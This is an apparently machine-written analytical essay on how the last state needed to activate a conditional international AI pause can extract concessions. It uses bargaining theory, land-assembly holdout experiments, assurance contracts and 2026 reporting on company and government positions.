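# Holdup by the last needed state in a conditional AI pause

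## Conditional AI pauses and the signature that activates them

A conditional AI pause is an agreement, or a set of pledges, to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) that binds nobody until enough states have joined. The condition protects early signers from having to stop their own laboratories while a rival's continue, but it also gives the last signer an advantage. Suppose the agreement takes effect once six named states have ratified it, and five have. The sixth government has spent a year telling the others that it favours a halt. Its negotiators now say it will ratify as soon as the five let it keep one large training cluster running and drop their export restrictions on chip-making machines. The five can accept these terms, refuse and keep competing to develop frontier AI, or negotiate a new agreement that needs only five ratifications.

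The sixth government is engaged in holdup, which means withholding a needed signature to obtain concessions. The standard example in economics is the owner of the last house on a block that a developer wants to clear, who can ask for far more than the house would otherwise sell for. Very little literature applies the idea to an AI pause, so most of the theory has to come from work on land assembly, environmental treaties, bargaining over ratification, and assurance contracts. An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that binds only if total promises reach a set level. A crowdfunding campaign that charges its backers only once it reaches its target is one example, and a conditional pause has the same structure.

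### Holdup, free riding and refusal

The activation threshold is the number, weight or list of signatories that brings the pause into force. In the example, it is a list of six states. "Signature" is shorthand for whatever act finally commits a state, which for a treaty is usually ratification. A state is pivotal when its signature would activate the pause, given who has already signed. Any of the six could have been pivotal, depending on who signed last. A state is irreplaceable if the other willing states cannot meet the threshold without it, whatever the order of signing. If the rule were instead "any six states" and eight were willing, the sixth to sign would still be pivotal but would not be irreplaceable. There would be two spare signatories, meaning willing states that could take its place, so the first five would have little reason to pay it much.

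Free riding means staying out of a pause to benefit from other states' restraint without restraining oneself. It resembles holdup because in both cases a state declines to sign, but a state that practises holdup wants something in return for joining, while a free rider prefers to stay out and hopes the others go ahead. A state can free ride only on a pause that happens without it, so the sixth state on the list of six cannot free ride, because there is no pause if it stays out. Under the any-six rule, two of the eight willing states can free ride, but those two have no leverage to demand anything for signing because their signatures are not needed. A threshold that makes every signature necessary therefore removes the temptation to free ride but makes holdup possible.

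A government may also refuse because it expects to lose more from the pause than others would offer in compensation. Outsiders will often struggle to tell this sincere refusal from holdup, since a government holding out for a better offer has good reason to sound as if its decision is final.

A side payment is anything a state receives for joining, such as money, technology, trade terms or security guarantees. Compensation is the part that covers the state's losses from joining. The holdup rent is anything beyond compensation that a last signatory gets because the others need its signature. Suppose joining would leave a state 6 units worse off overall, and the others give it 9. Then 6 units are compensation and 3 are rent. A state that would gain from the pause even without a side payment needs no compensation, so everything it extracts is rent. How much it can extract depends on each side's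 outside option, which is what a party gets if the pause never activates. For most parties, that is a continued race.

A compute allowance is a kind of side payment specific to AI pauses. It permits a state a set amount of AI computing power or training during the pause. It costs the other signatories no money, but it weakens the restraint they are trying to secure.

### Two meanings of "conditional"

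Writers on AI governance also use "conditional" for a pause that depends on a finding of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes one such pause, in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model comes under oversight. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, would audit the model at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure the developer paused.

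The institutes' verdict applies to states that have already joined, so no state can demand anything in return for its signature. A government might still pressure the institutes to reach the verdict it wants, but that is a problem of independence and calls for different remedies. Company pledges often take the same form. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the risk level labeled "critical" in its own policies, until it could build better controls.

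One treaty can contain both conditions. Existential Risk Observatory holds that its treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined. Holdup could therefore occur while states are deciding whether to join, before any auditor had looked at a model, even though "conditional" in the treaty's name refers to something else. From here on, "conditional pause" means a pause that depends on who joins.

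### What a published draft says about entry into force

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the few proposals for an AI halt written out article by article. It would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and put large clusters of AI chips under international inspection. None of its fifteen articles covers entry into force, and the draft doesn't specify how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

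Several duties nonetheless run from the date the treaty enters into force. Article V gives each party 120 days from then to locate its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. Article XIV schedules a review conference three years after the same date. The draft comes closest to naming necessary members in Article III, which reserves five of the fifteen seats on the treaty's executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. But Article III does not make their ratification a condition, and the council's quorum is two-thirds, so the ten elected members could meet without them.

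Article 24 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a default for such gaps. If a treaty doesn't say how it enters into force, and the negotiating states haven't agreed on this separately, it enters into force once all of them have consented to be bound. Applied to this draft, the default would make every negotiating state irreplaceable, which is about as favourable to holdup as a rule can be. That result should not be read as the drafters' intention, since they describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. Anyone who turned it into a real treaty would have to choose a threshold, and that choice would determine which states could hold out.

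The draft is much more explicit about states that stay outside. It sets a presumption against selling them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and Article XII permits sabotage, seizure or even military strikes against any state, party or not, that is working towards superintelligence. These measures put heavy pressure on a free rider, but they can't be applied to a state whose missing signature keeps the treaty from taking effect. The others would have to agree on sanctions separately, and in advance. The ban on large training runs also starts only at entry into force, so every laboratory may keep training while states haggle over the last signature, and any run finished before then breaks no rule.

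A second proposal shows that a state can be irreplaceable whatever the treaty's terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that favours a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. On those figures, a treaty that could activate without China would gain very little time, and few governments would want to trigger it. The gap between the two countries will have changed since then, but the argument holds as long as the gap is short. Scher and colleagues call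 both countries "essential stakeholders" whose strategic interests the agreement has to accommodate. They expect nearly all other states to follow in return for benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions if those benefits aren't enough. If they are right, the serious holdup risk comes from the United States and China.

### Who had offered what by 6 December 2026

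During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies moved towards slowing down, nearly always on the condition that others slowed too. In July more than 1,200 employees of the main laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts consulted by Nolan said the companies turned to Washington because none of them can credibly slow down alone without falling behind less cautious rivals.

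On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. The first is for each company to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and without conditions, but the other two need partners.

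Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed, saying the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so in September four executives, including Amodei, supported slowing development without committing to a pause.

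ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised the essay's ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, would be harder still. A full halt requires more of every signatory than any of these, and a state that gives up more by joining can claim more compensation before any of it counts as rent.

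Governments had moved less than the companies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the September summit in Washington, the governments named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", set a November deadline for its next meeting, and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. The governments reached no binding agreement on AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs of any kind.

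Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At home he had signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were on good terms but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected them to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

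Amodei gave the clearest statement of a participation condition in a post on X on 6 December. He argued that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quoted his phrase "truly global, verifiable pause", and Beijing had responded by 8 December.

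The post is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published only weeks before. There he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and building it safely is possible. A verified pause that includes China addresses only the first of these reasons. He therefore seems to support a pause, but only weakly, and he considers a looser slowdown more realistic. He also cannot bind the United States. In the terms used above, he has proposed a threshold with China on the list, but nobody has drafted the agreement it would belong to.

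No government appears to have opened an AI pause with an activation threshold for signature, and holdup in such a pause has been predicted but not observed. Amodei's low estimate of China's willingness to pause is not evidence of holdup. China could not free ride under his condition, because the United States would pause only if China did. China might still refuse outright or demand concessions for joining, and it has not yet been offered an agreement that would show which.

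## How the last needed state gains bargaining power

In the same example, five states have signed and a sixth state's signature would activate the pause. Let V be what the five together gain if the pause takes effect, compared with a continued race. Let v be what the sixth state gains from the pause before any side payment. v can be negative, since a state may lose more by stopping its own laboratories than it gains when others stop theirs. If the sixth state doesn't sign, there is no pause and everyone gets zero.

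Its signature creates a joint gain of V + v. The five can pass part of their gain to it as a side payment, t, which leaves them with V − t and leaves the sixth state with v + t. Economists usually predict t with Nash bargaining, a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In its general form, each side receives its outside option plus a fixed share of the joint gain. Call the last state's share a, its bargaining weight, which lies between 0 and 1. Then v + t = a(V + v), and so

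t = aV − (1 − a)v.

When a = 1/2 and V = 90, a sixth state that would gain 10 from the pause brings the joint gain to 100. Each side ends up with 50, so the sixth state receives a payment of 40. If it would instead lose 20, the joint gain is 70 and each side ends up with 35. The payment is then 55, of which 20 is compensation and 35 is holdup rent. The table shows the results for other values of v.

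| Last state's own gain from the pause (v) | Payment (t) | Compensation | Holdup rent | What the five keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| −20 | 55 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| −60 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The payment keeps rising as the last state's interest in the pause falls, but the rent peaks at v = 0, where the state is indifferent to the pause. It peaks there because a state that wants the pause would itself lose if talks failed, while a state that opposes it needs part of the joint gain as compensation. Below v = −90 there is no joint gain, so the state's refusal is sincere.

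The formula assumes that both sides know V and v. In practice v depends on how a government rates the dangers of AI and the value of its own laboratories, and outsiders can't verify either judgement. A state that would gain 10 but convinces the others that it would lose 20 collects 55 instead of 40. The five likewise have a reason to understate V.

Outside options affect the payment by changing how much each side gains from the agreement. Suppose the five could fall back on a pause among themselves that was worth 30 to them and nothing to the sixth state. Only 60 of their 90 would then depend on the sixth state's signature, and the payment at v = 10 would drop from 40 to 25.

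### Several irreplaceable states, paid in turn

The first signatories are worse off if they must win over several irreplaceable states one after another. Suppose three such states remain, each indifferent to the pause itself, and the first signatories pay each state when it signs. If a later state refuses, the first signatories don't get the earlier payments back.

With V = 100 and a = 1/2, the outcome can be found by working backwards from the last state. Its signature is worth 100 to the first signatories, whatever they have already spent, and it takes 50. The second-to-last state can foresee this. Its own signature is therefore worth only the remaining 50 to them, and it takes 25. The third-to-last state takes half of the remaining 25, and the first signatories keep the other 12.5. In general, the last state takes aV, the second-to-last takes a(1 − a)V, and after r such states the first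 signatories keep (1 − a)^r V.

Economists have studied this sequence mostly through land assembly, where a developer needs every plot on a site, and they usually call the problem "holdout". Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, derive the same halving for a developer who buys plots one by one when each sale is final. If the developer may instead cancel earlier purchases when a later owner refuses, everyone gets an equal share, or 25 each in the example above.

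In the example the first signatories keep little, but they do keep something, so they go ahead. For a worthwhile project to collapse, Miceli and Segerson need one more condition, which is that a single plot is worth less to the developer than to its owner. Let n be the number of plots, R the value of each to its owner, and u its value to the developer on its own. The project is worthwhile if the finished site is worth more than nR. But the developer will start buying only if the site is worth at least

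nR + (2^n − 1 − n)(R − u).

The added term is zero when u = R. When u is lower, the term more than doubles with each extra plot.

A state's loss from joining a pause corresponds to the owner's attachment to a plot. Suppose each of the three remaining states would lose 10 by joining and the first signatories would gain 60. The pause is worth having, since the total gain exceeds the total loss by 30. The last state to join would receive 35, which is its 10 of compensation plus half of the other 50, leaving 25. The state before it would receive 17.5, leaving 7.5. The first of the three needs 10 to break even, so the first signatories never open talks. They would need to gain at least 70 for talks to be worth opening.

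Miceli and Segerson also show what happens when the developer can spend money beforehand to make the project more valuable, and they reserve the word "holdup" for this narrower problem. The developer has already spent the money when bargaining starts, but the owners share in the value it creates. With three owners and even bargaining, the developer keeps one-eighth of any extra value, so it invests too little. Early signatories would be in the same position if they built an inspection system before the last three states had signed. They would pay the full cost of making the pause more reliable, but the last three states would get most of the benefit by demanding more in return for signing.

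### Why each state wants to sign late

In the sunk-payment sequence with a = 1/2, a state doubles the payment it receives each time it moves one place later. The incentive to sign later exists even when early signers receive no payment. In the earlier example with five states with V = 90 and a sixth with v = 10, suppose the five share their gains and costs equally. Each of the five gains 18 from the pause but keeps only 10 after contributing to the side payment, while the sixth ends up with 50. If all six are irreplaceable, any of them could have taken the sixth state's place by waiting, and a government that can see this has a reason not to sign first.

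Menezes and Pitchford (2000), in *The Hold-Out Problem*, model landowners who respond to this advantage by delaying the start of talks. In their later paper, *A model of seller holdout* (2004), two sellers each choose whether to attend the first round of negotiations. In equilibrium, one of them stays away only if the objects for sale are complements, meaning that the buyer values the pair at more than the sum of the parts. Stronger complementarity makes holdout more likely and increases the value it destroys. A pause among AI powers would be strongly complementary if one absent power could carry on and overtake the rest. A pause among states with little frontier development would be much less so, since each could stay out without changing much for the others.

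The waiting can destroy a large part of the pause's value. In an illustrative case with V = 100 and a = 1/2, two irreplaceable states remain, both indifferent to the pause. The first to sign gets 25, and the other then gets 50. A deal loses 2% of its value to both states every month. In the symmetric equilibrium, each signs with a probability of about 2% a month, just enough to make the other willing to keep waiting. The first signature takes 25 months on average, and the delay destroys a third of the pause's value. Neither state is misinformed or irrational, and each would rather sign at once for 25 than have no pause.

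Binding payments can produce delay even when the parties must negotiate. Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, analyses a central player who bargains with each of the others in turn and pays cash under binding contracts. If the players are patient enough, they may take a long time to agree, and the possible delay grows quickly with the number of players. With many players, they may never agree. Cai's 2003 paper, *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, lets the central player switch back and forth between the others to play some off against the rest. The longest possible delay still grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

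These results show what can happen in equilibrium, and the same models often have quicker equilibria too. Still, they make it hard to argue that governments will settle promptly just because delay harms all of them. They are also a reason to avoid a long list of required members, apart from any difficulty in persuading each one that a pause is wise.

### Evidence from laboratory bargaining

Nobody can observe what a plot is worth to its owner, so economists have tested these ideas on volunteers who bargain for cash. In a typical game, one buyer needs a unit from each of two sellers and has up to ten rounds to agree on prices. Each seller earns the price minus a cost the experimenter assigns. If the buyer fails to get both units, nobody earns anything, and in some versions each round of delay cuts all earnings by 10%.

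Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six treatments that varied the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under every procedure, and on average it raised the earnings of the people who responded to offers. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds than when they had one, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. But the extra rounds also gave people time to retreat from their opening positions, and nearly all the deals in the multi-round games eventually closed. Those games produced more value overall than the single-round ones, even when delay was costly.

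*The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011), a further experiment by the same group, varied the number of sellers from one to four. The buyer earned less when it faced more sellers, as the sunk-payment sequence would suggest. Delay costs again reduced holdout, but left both buyers and sellers with less money. Competition between sellers reduced both holdout and the buyer's total bill.

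DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, reviewed the experiments and found that land assembly failed 9.8% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 59.4% across studies. Sellers who held out earned more than sellers who didn't. Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, concluded that the holdout problem can reliably produce large losses. On this evidence, holdup is a profitable tactic that more often delays a deal than prevents it.

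The evidence that signing late helps is weaker. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2010) compared simultaneous and sequential bargaining between a buyer and two sellers. It also compared contracts that took effect only if the buyer got both plots with contracts that took effect regardless. When the buyer had to honour the first purchase even if the second fell through, theory predicted that the second seller would do better. In the laboratory, whenever one seller did better than the other under those contracts, it was the first. Most sellers in the sequential games also said they would rather go first.

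A possible explanation is that in the theory every deal closes, while real deals sometimes fail. A first seller with a firm contract keeps its money if the second negotiation breaks down, whereas a second seller who asks for too much gets nothing. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011), the published version, cautions that the games had only two sellers, complete information and no cost of delay. A government considering going last in a pause would face more parties and know much less about what the others would offer. It might sensibly prefer a modest concession now to a large one that depends on nobody else walking out.

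Early signers in a conditional pause may not get even that security. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas offered owners who agreed to sell a bonus if too few others agreed. The sale required several owners, but not all, to accept, and those who stayed out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher with the bonus than without it, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. People hold back partly because they get nothing for agreeing early if the project fails, and a fairly simple payment can make them more willing to agree.

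Buyers can also cause delay and failed deals. In the experiments reported in *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017), participants lost 18.8% of the available gains to these two problems when the buyer had no alternative to the sellers. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little, which Winn and McCarter call "buyer holdout". The first signatories to a pause would do the same if they treated every request from the last state as extortion and offered that state less than its real costs. Talks could then collapse even if the last state did not attempt holdup.

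Laboratory sellers also differ from states in a way that affects the size of the rent. They gain only the price from the finished project, so they have no other reason to want it built. A government with v = 10 has its own reason to want the pause, which makes its threat to block the pause harder to believe.

### Is the threat to refuse credible?

If the five could make a single final offer of nothing and then leave, the state with v = 10 would sign, since 10 is better than zero. The state with v = −20 would refuse that offer but accept one of 20 or slightly more, so its threat to refuse without compensation is credible. Its rent of 35 has a weaker basis, because it depends on keeping the five negotiating until they improve an offer that the state would accept if forced to. The same is true of the whole 40 that the willing state collects. A state that wants a pause can therefore seldom threaten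 to refuse for good, and its bargaining power comes mainly from its ability to delay.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described in 1956 how a bargainer might escape this weakness by giving up some of its freedom. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, restate the idea as a commitment to reject proposals, which may force concessions from an opponent who would otherwise have the upper hand. A president who has told voters that no pause is acceptable without a large compute allowance would be hurt politically by accepting less. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a formal model in which the power to commit comes from that kind of harm, so a promise to stand firm is stronger the more it would hurt to break it.

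When they negotiate, governments often point to the people who must ratify what they sign. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislators, interest groups and voters at the other. He used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would survive ratification at home. A small win-set can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a worse deal would fail at home, but it also reduces the chance that there is a deal both sides can ratify.

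The basic model can illustrate both effects. With V = 90, v = 10 and a = 1/2, the payment was 40 and each side ended up with 50. If the last state's legislature will reject any agreement that leaves the country with a gain of less than 60, the payment must be at least 50. The five will still pay 50 because that leaves them with 40, and the last state gains 10 more than it did without the constraint. But if the five also have legislatures, and these won't approve a payment above 45, there is no agreement both sides can ratify, even though a pause would have created a joint gain of 100.

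Some governments can plead such constraints more credibly than others. A US president can point to the Senate, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the members present. China's leadership has much firmer control over ratification, so foreign negotiators would be less likely to believe a claim that it couldn't get a deal ratified. Putnam concluded that a government with more autonomy at home may have a weaker bargaining position abroad. In talks on an AI pause, China would have to get its leverage from other sources, such as a greater willingness to wait.

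Experiments partly support Schelling's idea. In *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment* (Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt, 2014), the people making offers could commit themselves to a position. Those who did so earned more, especially when one person faced several others and holdout was likely, but commitment may also have led to more failed deals and less total value. In a pause negotiation, the people making offers would correspond to the first signatories. The first five governments can commit themselves just as the sixth can, and if they make a final offer that they would be embarrassed to improve, the sixth may gain little by holding out.

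To explain their results, Swope and colleagues divide the people who receive offers into two types. Sincere responders reject anything below the minimum they will accept. Strategic responders would accept the current offer but reject it in the hope of a better one. This strategy works only when both types are present. If everyone were strategic, the other side would know that a rejection was a bluff and would not raise its offer. A state that practises holdup therefore relies on there being states that really would refuse. This is one reason the first signatories would want to learn, before bargaining, how much each candidate would lose from a pause.

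More leverage can hurt the parties that hold it. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) studies one party that negotiates with the members of a group one after another. When that party is willing to pay a great deal, strengthening the group's bargaining position causes delay and leaves the group worse off. Several irreplaceable states, each with a strong domestic excuse for standing firm, could similarly end up with less than if they had weaker excuses and made a deal early.

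### What a fast AI race does to the cost of waiting

If holdup works mainly through delay, the side that minds delay less has the advantage. The economist Ariel Rubinstein made this precise in 1982 with a model in which two parties take turns to make offers while the value of a deal shrinks. When offers follow each other quickly, the last state's bargaining weight approaches

a = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂),

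where d₁ is the rate at which the first signatories lose value by waiting and d₂ is the last state's rate. As an illustration, let the first signatories lose 3% a month and the last state 1%. Then a is 3/4, and with V = 90 and v = 10 the payment is 65 rather than 40. If the rates are the other way round, a is 1/4 and the payment is 15.

Bargaining weight depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI progress accelerates and each month of delay destroys twice as much value for everyone, neither side gains bargaining weight. A faster race also doesn't necessarily prevent the loss from competition to sign last. In the earlier example of two states that each wait for the other to sign, raising the monthly loss from 2% to 10% cuts the average wait from 25 months to five, but the delay still destroys a third of the value.

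A fast race can also eliminate the joint gain. Suppose V starts at 90 and falls by 10% a month, because each new generation of models leaves less for a pause to prevent, while the last state's loss from joining stays at 20. After six months V is about 48 and the joint gain has dropped from 70 to 28. After fifteen months V is below 20 and no payment can make both sides better off, so a last state that needs compensation can lose the deal by waiting too long. The laboratory finding that people moderate their demands when delay is costly suggests that some governments would notice this in time, but the volunteers in those games had a table showing exactly what each round would cost them.

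The two rates depend heavily on what each state is doing during the talks. Under a conditional pause, the first signatories haven't stopped their laboratories, so they lose only what they would lose in a continued race. If they had stopped on their own and then sought partners, the last state would advance relative to them with every month of talks, and d₁ would be much higher. The condition therefore also strengthens the early signers' bargaining position.

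The effect of delay on the last state depends on where it stands in the race and on what the pause would freeze. A state that is behind but catching up may want a few more months to narrow the gap before a halt locks it in, and a state that is ahead may want them to widen its lead. In either case d₂ is low, and it can even be negative for a while, meaning the state gains by waiting. But a state that is falling behind would do well to sign before its rivals pull further away.

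Beliefs about danger matter at least as much. A government that expects the next generation of models to be uncontrollable loses a great deal with every month of delay in agreeing to a pause, wherever it stands in the race, while one that thinks such fears are exaggerated loses little. Other things equal, the more worried side makes concessions to the less worried side, so a privately alarmed government has a reason to sound calm until it has signed. This is a problem for advocates of a pause, because public alarm helps bring governments into negotiations but weakens the bargaining position of the most alarmed ones.

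Both sides may also believe that time favours them. If the last state thinks its bargaining weight is 3/4 and the first signatories think it is 1/4, the last state expects to receive 65 and the first signatories expect to pay 15. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, finds that extreme optimism of this kind can cause wasteful delay, while moderately optimistic parties agree at once if the game is long enough. Similarly, a research summary from the American Economic Association notes that profitable property developments can go unbuilt because holdouts overestimate their leverage. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to judge who gains from another six months of AI development without a market price to correct their estimates.

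## What assurance contracts solve, and how renegotiation reopens the problem

The sixth state's bargaining power depends on being able to ask for better terms. Most of the economists who developed the assurance contract assumed that nobody could. In their models, a contributor either accepts or rejects an offer with fixed terms. Conditional promises work very well under that assumption, which is much of the reason they appeal as a template for an AI pause.

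### Why a conditional promise works

Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, studied yes-or-no choices that affect other people. A person may help others by acting or, as in a pause, by holding back. Several outcomes can be stable, meaning that nobody wants to change course alone, but one is better for everybody than the rest. A government may therefore be able to help by steering people towards that outcome, even if it transfers no money once they get there.

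In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) separates two reasons why people fail to reach the better outcome, using the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Residents may stay at home because their work would be wasted if the others didn't help, or because the dike would protect them anyway if the others built it. The mayor can change these payoffs by announcing that work will start only if enough people sign up, or only if everyone does. The table gives the payoff to one resident.

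| Rule | Helps, others don't | Stays home, others don't help | Helps, others do too | Stays home, others help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts regardless | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough sign up | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Either condition removes the loss of 100, so signing up is no longer risky. But if the mayor requires only enough people, a resident still gains an extra 50 by staying at home while the others work. That gain disappears if the mayor requires everyone, because no dike is built when anyone stays at home. For a state, the loss of 100 corresponds to stopping its laboratories while its rivals carry on, and the 950 to carrying on while its rivals stop.

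Requiring everyone to sign still doesn't guarantee that the dike gets built. If each resident expects somebody else to refuse, signing achieves nothing, so a small nuisance such as the walk to the town hall is enough to keep everyone at home. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria in a town of 25 people, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studies a scheme in which people choose how much to give. For example, neighbours who want a streetlight each pledge any sum they like. A collector buys the light if the pledges cover the cost and returns the money otherwise. When the pledges exactly cover the cost, nobody gains by giving less, since even a tiny cut would lose the light. Bagnoli and Lipman show that the neighbours will buy any light worth more to them together than it costs, provided they never make pledges that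 are bound to be bad for them and don't expect others to.

Bagnoli and Lipman's result doesn't determine how much each person pays. In one of their examples, the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Neither will pledge more than 0.6, so each must pledge at least 0.4 to get the light, and any split within those limits can be an equilibrium. They note that their game is essentially a simpler form of one of Nash's bargaining games, in which people demand shares of a sum and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the sum. If a neighbour could pledge publicly and irrevocably, the first to pledge 0.4 would have the advantage, because the other would have to pay 0.6 or go without.

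The result also holds only if the good is all or nothing. Suppose the neighbours want two lights, and each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. One of them can cut their pledge by 1 and lose only the second light, so the pair end up with too few lights. A pause that could take weaker and stronger forms would have the same problem, because a state could insist on a compute allowance and count on the others to accept a weaker pause rather than none.

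### When the last signer can change the terms

When every signature is necessary, nobody can free ride, but the other signers would also pay a lot for the last signature. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the contract and sets the price. All the entrepreneur's profit comes from cases in which each signer knows the project will fail without them, because they then treat it as a private purchase and will pay up to its full value to them. The entrepreneur collects that value by fixing the price in advance, but the last signer would collect it if they could set the price instead.

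Suppose again that five states gain V = 90 from a pause, and that a sixth state's own gain, v, is either 10 or −20. The table shows what each side ends up with under four rules for the last signature.

| Rule for the last signature | Sixth state / the five, v = 10 | Sixth state / the five, v = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, no payment | 10 / 90 | no pause |
| Fixed terms, payment of 25 | 35 / 65 | 5 / 65 |
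| Open terms, even bargaining | 50 / 50 | 35 / 35 |
| Sixth state makes one final proposal | 100 / 0 | 70 / 0 |

Under fixed terms, a willing sixth state signs without being paid. It has no reason to delay, since signing last brings it no more than signing first. But if the sixth state would lose 20 by joining, it won't sign under the same terms, and a pause with a joint gain of 70 is lost. Writing a payment of 25 into the terms saves the pause in both cases, though the money may go to a state that would have signed without it. Whoever drafts fixed terms has to guess v, and can't correct a guess that turns out too optimistic.

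Fixed terms also give the drafter much power. Tabarrok's entrepreneur charges each signer just under what the good is worth to them and keeps nearly all of the gain, unless competition forces the price down. The first signatories to a pause could likewise try to write terms that give them most of the gain. Other governments might then refuse a treaty that would benefit them slightly, because they resent how much more it would benefit the drafters.

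Work from 2026 on contracts that need every signature has covered only fixed terms. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) describes contracts in which each player promises to forfeit something for defecting, and no money passes between players. For example, two suspects face five years in prison each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. They agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Each suspect then serves less time by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent and nobody serves the extra years. In general, the penalty has to exceed the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do.

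Fligler concludes that if such a contract takes effect only when all players sign, signing is strictly dominant, meaning it is better than refusing no matter what the others do. By the usual definition it is only weakly dominant, because a signature changes nothing when somebody else has refused. The more important limit for a pause is that the players can only sign or refuse. The contract gives each suspect four more years of freedom. If one suspect could wait for the other to sign and then ask for money, he could demand any amount up to what those four years are worth to the other.

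### Can governments promise not to reopen the terms?

In a note, Tabarrok assumes that someone can enforce the contract. He says the entrepreneur would pay as promised for the same reason that a lottery pays prizes after selling its tickets.

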